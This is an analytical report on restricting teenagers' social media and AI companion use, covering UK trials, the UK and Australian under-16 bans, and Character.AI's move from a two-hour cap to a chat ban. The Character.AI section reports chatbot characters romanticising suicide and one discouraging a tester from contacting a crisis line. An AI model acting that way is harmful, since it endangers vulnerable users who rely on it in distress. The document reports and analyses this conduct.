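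A curfew starting at 9 p.m. would plausibly help sleep more than South Korea's, which started at midnight and had no detectable effect on sleep. Many British teenagers are online between nine and midnight, and control participants called the evening their busiest time on social media. But the UK evidence is much weaker than the Korean evidence. Savanta doesn't report hours of sleep or how many teenagers slept better. It ranks the groups by what people said in interviews, and those people knew which limit they had lived under and that the government wanted to know about sleep. Some of them would have reported an improvement regardless of how they slept.

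Some families in the cap group also added a curfew, which may explain part of that group's better sleep. The gap between the curfew and the cap alone could therefore be wider than the interviews suggest. However, many families in the curfew group had already kept phones out of the bedroom and noticed little change. Only the other families could have benefited from the curfew, and the trial provides no way to tell how many there were.

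Removing the apps gave the clearest gains in concentration. Participants felt that it separated study from distraction more sharply than the other limits did. The cap also helped some teenagers, who saved their minutes for after they had revised. But exams may explain some of these gains. May is the start of the main exam season for 16- and 18-year-olds in England, and teenagers with exams in a few weeks tend to concentrate harder anyway, while their friends are less active online. The control group faced the same exams, which helps the comparison a little, but Savanta has no test scores or hours of study to compare. Some teenagers also used short TikTok videos to revise or planned group revision on Snapchat, and a few parents put the apps back for that reason.

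In all three groups, the first week brought boredom, irritation and arguments, which some parents compared to withdrawal, and then most teenagers settled down. Mood varied most in the removal group, where some felt calmer than they had in a long time and others were unhappy all month. Heavy users had the hardest first week but were also among the most likely to report a clear benefit by the end. This fits the American finding that cutting down most helps heavy users who already have symptoms, but they may also simply have been relieved to have got through the month.

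For a minority, a night-time block removed a way of coping. A 17-year-old in the curfew group who struggles with mental health described the phone as "a means of escape" that mattered most at night, and called losing it completely unfair. Savanta heard similar accounts from some families with neurodivergent children. A curfew on AI companions would cause the same problem, probably more often, because many teenagers use chatbots to talk about their feelings.

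### Friends who were still online

The worst effect of removing apps was that teenagers lost touch with friends, mostly because they lost Snapchat. They used it to message each other and plan their weekends, and many thought of it as a messaging service rather than social media. Parents assumed their children would switch to WhatsApp, which stayed available, but many couldn't because it requires phone numbers and they didn't have their friends' numbers. Some also thought of WhatsApp as an app for parents. One 16-year-old reported feeling "chronically out of the loop". Others told friends they were grounded because that was easier than explaining.

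The cap hurt friendships differently. Teenagers could still message, but they dropped out of conversations when their time ran out and were among the last to hear about plans. Many learned to scroll less and save their minutes for messages, which Savanta counts as a benefit. The curfew harmed friendships least. Teenagers missed late-night group chats and woke to a backlog of messages, but they could talk to their friends all day.

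Half-term, in the last week of May, made the limits harder to bear for teenagers with nothing planned, since they couldn't see their friends at school. Teenagers who had trips or sport found the limits easier that week.

Like other trials that restrict individuals, this one almost certainly overstates the social harm of a limit that covers everyone, because each participant was usually the only restricted person in a group of friends. That may also have reduced the benefits. A girl who knows that her friends are chatting until midnight may lie awake wondering what they are talking about, and under a general curfew she would have less to miss. The trial probably makes app removal in particular look worse than it would be if it applied to everyone, but the size of the difference is unknown.

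After the month, many families in the curfew group kept some version of the curfew, often with a later start. Participants commonly suggested starting at 10 or 10.30 p.m. and allowing more freedom at weekends. Families in the daily limit group liked the idea of a limit but wanted it set at 30 to 120 minutes. Families in the app removal group were the least likely to want to continue unchanged, and most saw removal as a short reset.

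### The Bradford trial

Researchers in Bradford and Cambridge have designed a study that avoids many of these problems. *The IRL Trial*, short for "In Real Life", plans to recruit about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 secondary schools in Bradford. The trial assigns limits at random to whole year groups, so that most of a pupil's classmates are in the same position. Every school has at least one restricted and one unrestricted year group.

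Pupils in the restricted year groups install an app that, for six weeks, limits their total social media use to one hour a day and blocks it between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. The app also covers web browsers on the phone, which families in Savanta's trial reported as a way around the restrictions. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp stay open, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. The other pupils install the same app, but it only records their screen time. All pupils fill in a questionnaire before and after the six weeks. The main outcome is anxiety, and the researchers will also ask about depression, sleep and bullying, among other things.

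With this design, parents' beliefs no longer decide who gets which limit, and the researchers can see how much pupils use their phones without asking them. But pupils can still switch to a laptop or a second phone, and the researchers still rely on pupils' own answers to measure anxiety and sleep. The trial does not test a ban, and it applies the cap and the curfew together, so if anxiety falls, the researchers won't know which of the two was responsible.

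Randomising whole year groups also means that each pupil's answers add less information, because pupils in the same year share teachers, friends and exam timetables. If 2% of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups, which is plausible for this kind of outcome, 4,500 pupils in 33 year groups would give about as much information as 1,200 pupils randomised individually. That would be enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.16 standard deviations, or a slightly smaller one using the earlier questionnaire. The trials of young adults in the previous section suggest an average benefit for depression of perhaps 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. The trial should therefore detect an effect of that size in younger teenagers if one exists, but only narrowly.

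The researchers had published no results by early December 2026. They planned to enrol pupils from September 2026 to the end of March 2027, so the last would finish their six weeks in mid-May, only about a fortnight before the national ban begins. After that, a comparison group of under-16s with free access to social media would be very hard to find in Britain.

### What the government decided

The government announced its plans on 15 June 2026. According to DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), it would ban social media companies from providing services to under-16s, switch off risky functions by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, and restrict sexualised AI chatbots, among other measures. DSIT pointed to a public consultation in which nine in ten parents backed the ban and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should be kept off at least some platforms. The consultation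 drew more than 116,000 responses, according to Slaughter and May's *UK to ban social media for under 16s*. Respondents chose to take part, so these shares are not estimates of national opinion.

The trial can have had only a limited influence on this announcement, because Savanta still had about a quarter of its second interviews to do that day and published its report a month later, on 14 July. DSIT may have seen early findings. Later, in July, the UK government proposed to block social media by default for 16- and 17-year-olds between midnight and 6 a.m., mute notifications overnight, and turn off autoplay and personalised feeds. Teenagers would be able to change the defaults, whereas parents held the passcode in the trial.

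| Limit | Ages | What it covers | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: apps removed | 13–17 | Six apps on the teenager's phone | Parents |
| Ban from May 2027 | Under 16 | Accounts on about 11 platforms | Platforms, after an age check |
| Trial: curfew | 13–17 | The same six apps, 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Parents |
| Planned default | 16–17 | Social media, midnight to 6 a.m. | Platforms, unless the teenager switches it off |

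The ban resembles the limit that families in the trial least wanted to keep, but much of what they disliked came from being the only ones under it, which weakens the objection to a ban. Many parents and some teenagers told Savanta they would prefer a rule from outside the family that applied to everybody, as a ban does. A ban also spares parents the work of keeping track of laptops and old phones at home.

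Participants also wanted strict limits for younger children and more freedom with age. The government's plan has two steps, but the change at 16 will still be abrupt. Pupils in England turn 16 at different points in the same school year, so halfway through it only about half of a class will be old enough for an account. Some of the isolation that Savanta heard about could return in those classes.

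The government intends to exempt messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal from the ban, according to the *Fact sheet* (2026) from DCMS, the culture department that now leads on the policy. But the government expects to include Snapchat, which the teenagers in the trial missed most. Snapchat has stories and recommended videos as well as messages, so there is a case for including it. Still, younger teenagers will have to collect one another's phone numbers before the ban starts, or they will have the same trouble as Savanta's removal group, at least for a while.

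The trial offers much less support for the midnight default. The curfew that helped families began at 9 p.m., and parents controlled it. Participants who found that too early mostly asked for an hour or so more. A midnight start leaves the whole evening open, and South Korea's experience suggests that it will do little for the average teenager. Teenagers can also turn the default off. One 13-year-old told Savanta, about an ordinary time limit on the phone, "every time it comes up, I just press ignore".

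The default might work better than TikTok's reminder if changing it takes one visit to a settings menu and teenagers never get round to it. Muted notifications could also help those who want to sleep but keep getting woken. The Mental Health Foundation's *Digital curfew is one step on the path to wider reform* calls the measure sensible but argues that companies should have to prove their products safe before selling them.

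The government formally proposed the ban on 8 December 2026, when it laid regulations in Parliament. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) gives a start date of 26 May 2027. From that date, platforms covered by the rules must use "highly-effective age checks" to keep under-16s out. The government expects the rules to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest, and Ofcom will publish the final list in May. *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) reports that Ofcom will be able to fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

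A platform falls under the ban if users can see one another's content and it has either an infinite feed or "persuasive features", such as likes and recommendation algorithms, together with prominent ways for users to interact. An app in which each user talks only to a chatbot seems to fall outside that definition, as it does Virginia's. A social platform can also avoid the ban by dropping those features, for example by replacing an infinite feed with a simple one. That could be a good result if companies make the change.

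The ban's biggest difference from the trial is that it includes YouTube. Many teenagers in Savanta's trial turned to YouTube when their other apps were unavailable. Under the ban they will lose their YouTube accounts too, although they may still be able to watch without one. The government has promised further regulations by May to stop platforms from offering infinite feeds to logged-out users. It plans to set out the overnight default for 16- and 17-year-olds by the same date, so that measure has no legal force yet.

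Anna Sabine, culture spokesperson for the opposition Liberal Democrats, warned that children would move to smaller and possibly more harmful platforms that the ban does not reach. The trial can't test that, because its teenagers had easy access to YouTube and a second device and little need to look for other platforms. The Youth Endowment Fund found that the teenagers closest to violence, who are among those the ban is most meant to protect, were the ones who said they would get around it. Researchers plan to use two decades of data to study how the restrictions affect young people's health and wellbeing, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children's mental health* (2026).

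## Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

In December 2025, Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms, and Britain is following. The ban has closed many accounts but kept few children off the platforms. The official evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), found that the share of 10-to-15-year-olds with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in the first three months. The share who used the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

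### What the law requires

Parliament passed the law in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. A study for the government had found that 96% of 10-to-15-year-olds used social media. About 70% had seen harmful content there and more than half had experienced cyberbullying, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), a medical journal editorial.

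Companies must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. eSafety considers that the law covers ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. It cannot declare a platform covered, so each company has to assess whether the law applies to it, and a court would settle any dispute. Several smaller services, including Bluesky, Yubo and Lemon8, have told eSafety they think the law applies to them. The rules exclude services that are mainly for messaging or games. An app in which each user talks only to a chatbot also seems to fall outside the ban, and Australia regulates AI companions through separate codes.

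A company does not break the law just because some under-16s still have accounts. To win a penalty in court, eSafety has to show which steps the company could have taken, how effective and costly they would have been, and which ones it took. The maximum penalty when the ban began was A$49.5 million, which Meta earns in a few hours. Children and parents face no penalties, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*. The ban applies only to accounts, so a child can still legally watch YouTube without logging in.

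### How platforms check ages

Companies are not allowed to rely only on the date of birth a user enters. Besides age estimates and identity checks, they can use bank records or ask the phone's app store for the user's age range. eSafety recommends layering these methods, so that an account with signs of a young user has to pass progressively stronger checks.

Software that estimates age from a face is good at telling a 10-year-old from a 25-year-old but makes more mistakes near the cut-off of 16. If its estimates are typically wrong by a year or more, it will often judge a 15-year-old to be 16 or older. Some platforms made this problem worse, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on the ban's first three months. At least one invited users who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered their age wrongly. eSafety thinks many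 14- and 15-year-olds kept their accounts this way.

Some platforms also let users repeat the same age check more than ten times, although suppliers of the technology recommend no more than five attempts. If a check wrongly passed a 15-year-old one time in five and each attempt were independent, 67% of 15-year-olds would pass within five attempts and 89% within ten. Real attempts use the same face, so they aren't independent and the true figures would be lower, but extra attempts still raise the chance of passing.

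Other gaps had little to do with the accuracy of the technology. Most platforms did not run a proper age check when someone opened an account. When a child gave an honest birth date, some platforms blocked them for only a few hours, after which the child could try again with an earlier date. Parents who reported their child's account sometimes had to prove they were the parent, for example with a lawyer's letter.

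No one has published a national error rate for these checks. In the official evaluation, 18.2% of the children who still had an account said that a platform's check had got their age wrong, equivalent to about 8% of all 10-to-15-year-olds. These figures leave out the children whom the checks caught, so they are not error rates. The share ranged from 9% of remaining account holders on Instagram to 20% on Snapchat, which could be because Snapchat checked more of its users.

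Age checks can also lock out people who are old enough. eSafety received some complaints about this but saw no widespread problem, which may only mean that platforms were checking few people. If platforms checked 15 million older users and wrongly rejected 1%, 150,000 people would have to prove their age some other way. Stricter checks would keep out more 15-year-olds but would also wrongly reject more older users.

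### Accounts closed and accounts kept

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. By early March, they had removed or restricted more than 300,000 others. Meta puts its total for the first year at 1.5 million, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

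The 4.7 million closed accounts overstate the change in children's lives. Many children have several accounts, and some of the closed ones were inactive. eSafety wanted those closed too, so that children couldn't switch to them. Before the ban, children in the evaluation had used an average of about 1.36 accounts in the past month, counting one per platform. Three months later, the average was 1.10. Australia has roughly two million children of this age, so the fall amounts to about half a million accounts in regular use, or around a tenth of the 4.7 million.

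eSafety's evaluation is the best source on what children did after the ban. eSafety surveyed 4,121 children and one parent of each in November and December 2025, then surveyed a smaller group of them again in March and April 2026. The results cover the 803 children who were still under 16.

| Platform | Had an account, before | Had an account, after | Used it, before | Used it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
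| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| Any of the ten | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Of every 100 children, 52 had an account before the ban. Three months later, 37 of them still had at least one, and 13 had none. Of those 13, ten were still using the platforms without an account of their own, and three had stopped. Five of the 100 had no account before the ban but had one afterwards.

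Children could give several reasons why they still had an account. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% said that their account listed them as 16 or older. Fewer had used someone else's identity or fooled a check (12%), had a parent's help (11%), opened a new account after losing one (9%) or used a VPN (7%). Unlike young gamers in China, few Australian children needed a workaround, because many platforms had not checked their ages. More of them will probably look for one as the checks improve.

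Parents reported a much larger drop in account ownership than children did. In eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026), 898 parents of 8-to-15-year-olds reported that the share of children with an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. The surveys of parents and children cover different ages, which may explain some of the gap, but parents also seem to have become less aware of their children's social media use. Among children who said they had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23% to 33%, and it reached 49% among 10-to-12-year-olds.

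Later studies by other researchers support what the children reported. One found that 85% of 12-to-15-year-olds were still using social media six months into the ban, as Stanciuc reports in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (2026). Researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026 for a study in JAMA Pediatrics, covered in Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Of these, 57 had lost an account and 60 had been asked to verify their age, but 105 (77%) had kept or opened at least one account. With a sample this small, the share among teenagers in general could easily be 70% or 84%, still a large majority.

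### Where the time went

Children did not report using social media less often, and about three in five still used it at least daily. The share who used messaging services every day rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. One parent described a daughter who collected her friends' phone numbers before the ban and set up a WhatsApp group, which many teenagers in the British trial had not managed to do.

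After the ban, boys used social media slightly less often, and the share of boys who used any of the ten platforms fell from 87% to 81%. Girls used social media as often as before and messaging services more often, so messaging seems to have added to their time online.

Among social apps outside the ten that the ban covers, Pinterest gained the most young users. Its share rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Reddit and Kick also gained users, even though the ban covers them. eSafety acknowledges that some of this may be ordinary movement between apps.

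There is little sign so far of a large move to obscure or poorly regulated apps. Downloads of RedNote, Yope and Lemon8 jumped when the ban began, according to Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban*, but eSafety found no matching rise in use. By March and April, 1.9% of children had used Lemon8 in the past four weeks and 0.8% had used RedNote. The earlier survey did not ask about either app, so it is unclear how much their use grew. The survey would also miss children who had moved to apps that were not on eSafety's list.

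The evaluation found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions, but the survey could easily have missed a small shift. If a third of the children who lost all their accounts had each moved up one step on the survey's six-point scale of AI use, they would make up about 4% of the sample and raise the average by 0.04 points, far too little to detect among 803 children. The survey also covered all three kinds of AI in one question, so a child who switched from using ChatGPT for homework to using a companion app just as often would have given the same answer as before. Companies had also closed too few active accounts to create much demand for a substitute, so a more effective ban might produce a larger move to companions.

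### Sleep, mood, bullying and asking for help

eSafety found no significant change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress after three months. Time spent with friends and family, and on sport and the arts, also stayed about the same. Most children (65%) said the ban had had no effect on them, while 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one. Before it began, 44% had expected a negative effect, so for many children the worst fears did not come true.

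These results can't show whether losing social media helps children, because so few lost it. If the 13% of children who lost all their accounts had benefited by 0.25 standard deviations, the top of the likely range from the trials of young adults, the average across all children would have improved by about 0.03. The smallest statistically significant change in the evaluation was 0.09. Even a ban that everyone obeyed might not do much for the average child. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that earlier reviews found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health.

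Bullying shows no clear change either. eSafety received about as many complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts in January and February 2026 as in the same months of 2025. But complaints depend on children's willingness to report as well as on the amount of bullying. Some groups had worried that children would stop asking for help for fear of losing their accounts, and eSafety now tells children that it won't pass their accounts on to the platforms. The steady number of complaints suggests that most were not put off. But a child whose parents don't know about an account may find it harder to tell them when something goes wrong.

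The ban did change what children believe about their peers. The share who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. If that continues, the ban could make it normal not to have an account, which trials of individuals can't do. A half-enforced ban can also leave the children who obey it worse off. One parent told eSafety that a 14-year-old left Snapchat when the law changed, enjoyed being disconnected, and then went back because friends were still there.

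### Why the first year settles little

The official evaluation compares children's survey answers with the same children's answers a few months earlier, but other things besides the ban changed in those months. The first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second during term. Children reported doing more homework in the second survey, which eSafety suggests may be due more to the school calendar than to the ban.

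The children also got older between the surveys, and older children use social media more. Before the ban, 78.9% of 10-to-12-year-olds and 92.4% of 13-to-15-year-olds used the platforms, a gap of about 4.5 points for each year of age. Without the ban, use would probably have risen by about a point, so the ban may have cut it by five or six points rather than the 4.4 measured. Children may also have been less willing to admit to using social media after the ban, which would make the true fall smaller.

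A comparison group would help with most of these problems. The obvious choice is 16- and 17-year-olds. The second survey included 218 of them, but eSafety left them out of its analysis. They would be an imperfect comparison because some had turned 16 only after the first survey and many have younger friends, so the ban could affect them too. The JAMA Pediatrics study avoids the effect of ageing by comparing 14- and 15-year-olds in July 2026 with teenagers of the same ages in February 2024. It found similar daily use, but other changes over those two and a half years could have hidden an effect of the ban or made one appear where there was none.

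Better evidence is coming. eSafety planned to run further surveys at six, 12 and 24 months and to collect smartphone records, which don't depend on children's honesty. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a study that will question young people four times. But the ban began nationwide on a single day, so researchers will have no comparison group of Australian under-16s who were allowed to keep their accounts.

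### Two readings of the same figures

Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety commissioner, described the change in account holding as a 20% decrease and said that the ban aims at long-term cultural change, according to MLex (2026). Her figure is correct, since account holding fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but about seven in ten children with accounts kept at least one. The share who use the platforms matters more for the harms the ban is meant to prevent, and that fell by only a twentieth.

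Communications Minister Anika Wells blamed the companies in March, saying Big Tech was failing, according to EducationHQ. When critics pointed to the number of teenagers still online, the government compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Drinking laws can be worth having even though some teenagers get round them, but a shop can ask for identification at every sale, whereas half of the children who kept accounts said a platform had never asked.

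An article published by AEI, an American think tank, argues that every method of checking age is easy to get round or prone to errors. Social media companies urged caution about the early data on the ban, according to iTnews (*Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*).

The evidence from the first few months favours the government, since poor technology can't be the reason a check failed if the platform never ran it. However, eSafety both enforces the law and evaluates it, and it based its conclusion that platform inaction was the main cause on answers that children picked from a list. Some of the children who said nobody had asked their age had probably given a false one years earlier, which the platform may have had little reason to doubt. The critics' argument will matter more once platforms check everyone, because the remaining accounts will then mostly belong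 to children whose ages the checks got wrong.

Enforcement has been slow. In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on action by mid-year. In June the government proposed doubling the maximum penalty to A$99 million and letting eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026). By October eSafety was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). Days later, Meta faced a separate class action over alleged harm to children (de Guzman, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*, 2026).

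Australia's highest court heard challenges to the ban at the start of November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), and had not announced a ruling by early December.

Wells now says that tougher penalties have made companies lock more teenagers out, and has warned of stricter rules if companies don't comply, according to Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026). The evaluation's published figures stop in April, before the tougher penalties and the warning. The 12-month survey, which eSafety scheduled for November and December 2026, should show whether children have lost access or companies have only closed more accounts.

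## Character.AI: a two-hour cap followed by a ban

In the autumn of 2025 Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, reduced that limit over four weeks, and then stopped them from chatting with its characters. The same teenagers therefore experienced a cap and then a ban, on the kind of service that lawmakers now want to regulate. The company went bankrupt a year later. The figures disclosed in court cover its money and its accounts, so they don't show where the teenagers went or how they reacted to losing access.

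### From filters to a ban

Character.AI presented its service as safe for anyone aged 13 or over. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its characters. Her lawsuit was the first of its kind, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Other families later alleged that their teenagers had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026).

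The company first tried to make the chat safer. In the month of Garcia's lawsuit it began to block sexual dialogue with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025). Soon afterwards Harrison Dupré and colleagues at the news site Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. Their profiles often advertised skill in suicide prevention, but in conversation the characters romanticised suicide, and one discouraged a tester from contacting a crisis line. The filters had failed on the subject the company had most reason to check. However, the reporters had gone looking for such characters, so their work doesn't show how many teenagers encountered one.

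On 18 August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta were misleading children with AI mental health services, according to PPC Land. A group of state attorneys general also wrote to AI companies about child safety that summer.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and "ramp down" that allowance over the following weeks (Fortune (2025)). The two-hour limit took effect on the day of the announcement, according to Techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, which carries The Verge's report.

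Under-18s kept their accounts. They could still read their old conversations, and the company said it was working on ways for them to make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, a copy of Ars Technica's report. They could still generate images, within safety limits (EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*). The measure was therefore a ban on one feature, chat, but chat was what made the service a companion.

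The replacement features do more to limit attachment than to limit explicit or violent content. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes Stories as a feature in which a teenager sets up a scenario and AI characters act it out with one another. No character talks to the teenager as a friend or lover, but the attorney general alleges that the scenarios still include explicit relationships and violence.

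### Why the company went further than a cap

Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told The New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment". He called the ban the right thing to do while the long-term effects on teenagers were unknown, and pointed to OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable. The company also cited input from regulators and parents, according to TechBriefly (2025).

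A daily cap was poorly suited to preventing the harms that the company was being sued over. It shortens each day's conversation, but the user can continue it the next day. A boy who talks to the same character for two hours a day spends 60 hours with it in a month, and the families' lawsuits describe attachments that grew over months. A cap also does nothing about what a character writes in the first ten minutes.

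The ban also cost Character.AI little. Fewer than 10% of its users said they were minors, according to Techyes. Its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's report of the court filings. If minors brought in revenue in proportion to their numbers, losing all of them would have cost at most about $500,000 a month. Because the average user cost more in computing than they brought in, ending minors' chats may even have saved money. A company that profits from teenagers would find a ban much harder, so Character.AI's example is weak evidence that other companies will impose one unprompted.

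Child safety advocates praised the ban, and a lawyer for the families called it a step in the right direction, but some doubted from the start that the age checks would work (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025)).

Others object to such bans in principle. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective ideas from social media, including blanket bans and age verification. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children can keep using helpful tools. Character.AI's experience is some evidence against this approach, because the company had tried a targeted safeguard a year earlier and reporters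 still found dangerous characters, though better filters might have done more. But the ban also took chat away from teenagers who used it for harmless fiction, which is the kind of loss Ambrose worries about.

### How the company decides who is a minor

In addition to the birth date a user enters, Character.AI uses an "age assurance model" it built, software that infers whether someone is under 18 from the kinds of character they choose to chat with, combined with other data from the site and from outside companies. It said it would run new and existing users through the model and move anyone flagged as under 18 to the teenage version (Techyes). The signals include users' conversations and information from connected social media accounts. If the in-house tool and outside services such as Persona, an identity-checking company, can't determine a user's age, Character.AI may ask for a face scan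 or a government ID, according to TechBriefly.

This is a stronger design than most platforms used in the first months of Australia's ban, but it could wrongly flag many adults. Character.AI has about 20 million monthly users, nearly all of whom say they are adults. Suppose 18 million say so and one million of them are really under 18. If the model catches 80% of those minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, which would be good performance for software that works from chat habits, it would flag 800,000 minors and 850,000 adults.

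| | Really under 18 | Really 18 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags them | 800,000 | 850,000 |
| Model does not flag them | 200,000 | 16,150,000 |

More than half of the people flagged would be adults, who would have to prove their age or lose the service. If the company set the model to flag fewer adults, it would miss more minors. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever minors are a small share of the people being checked. 404 Media lists "invasive age verification" among the changes that it thinks made the app worse.

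Software that estimates age from a user's choice of characters may also mistake an adult who likes cartoon characters for a 14-year-old, or a 15-year-old who chats only with romantic characters for a 25-year-old. The second mistake is worse, because that 15-year-old is having the conversations the ban is meant to stop.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, six weeks after the ban took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the restriction works only on users who admit to being under 18, and that children can easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. This may be true even if the age-detection software works well, because a new account has no chat history to analyse and a child with a false birth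 date would probably get in at first. It matters more whether that child is still chatting a month later, which a quick test with a new account can't show.

In November 2026, Character.AI had more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million were registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). That share, about 10%, is much the same as the share of users who had admitted to being minors in 2025. If the model had found a great many minors posing as adults, and the company had corrected their records, the share should have risen well above the 2025 figure. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the earlier figure covers users and the later one American accounts, and the company may flag people without changing their registered age.

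### Where the teenagers went

The count of 2.1 million accounts also doesn't measure how many teenagers kept using the app, because the ban doesn't delete accounts. A girl who last opened the app in November 2025 counts the same as one who makes a story every day.

The company's computing bill is a slightly better measure of use, because every message costs money to answer. Bot Mutiny reports a bill of $56.1 million for January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, which is 30% less than the monthly figure for 2025. But over the same period the company moved to cheaper hardware and began adapting freely available models instead of building its own, and either change would have cut the bill even if people chatted as much as before. Adults also had reasons to leave, because the company replaced models that users liked, filled the app with adverts and added content filters, according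 to 404 Media. One user described the new model as "lobotomized". Even a count of all users' chats would therefore combine the effects of these changes with the effect of the ban.

According to Techyes, Character.AI's chief executive, Anand, has said that under-18s had already left for less safe platforms earlier in 2025, before the ban. That would be a harmful kind of displacement, but Anand gave no data. The claim also suited the company, since it implied that stricter services lose users to laxer ones unless everybody follows the same rules. If Anand was right, though, a complete ban on chat should have pushed out many more teenagers than the earlier, milder restrictions did.

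Download figures for rival companion apps can't reliably show where these teenagers went because, as with the app sales in China, nobody knows how old the downloaders are. The figures would also miss teenagers who switched to a general chatbot, which may be the most common move. A teenager who lost a Character.AI confidant could turn to ChatGPT the same evening without downloading anything. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how each service responds to a distressed child, and a general chatbot may respond better than a character designed to stay in role.

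Finding out would require surveying former users about what they did in the weeks after losing chat, ideally with logs from their phones. Character.AI could identify those users, and it still held their accounts as of late 2026.

### Did the four weeks make it easier?

Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that some children might be at risk of self-harm or suicide if they were separated from a companion too quickly. She urged parents to watch for emotional changes in the weeks afterwards (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). Her warning was a prediction made before the ban took effect, but it fits the accounts of some teenagers in the British trial, who lost a way of coping when the curfew blocked their apps.

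A gradual reduction seems a sensible answer to that risk, but the one Character.AI chose helped the heaviest users least. If the company cut the two-hour allowance evenly, by about half an hour a week, a girl who had been chatting for five hours a day lost three of them on the first day, with no warning, and the other two over four weeks. A boy who chatted for 45 minutes a day would have noticed nothing until about ten days before the end. Halpern would worry about the girl. Starting from each user's usual hours and cutting a fixed share every week would have been gentler on her, but she would have spent more hours in the meantime with a chatbot the company had decided was unsuitable for her.

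The four weeks may have helped by giving teenagers notice, with time to finish a story, say goodbye to a character or tell a parent. They could also reread their old conversations after the ban, which might comfort some and keep others from moving on.

Most teenagers in the British trial settled down after a difficult first week, but they knew the limits would end after a month, and they could still see their friends at school. A teenager who confided in a character can't meet it outside the app. For a minority of users, losing a character could be much harder than losing Instagram, and the average results could look reassuring even if these users were struggling.

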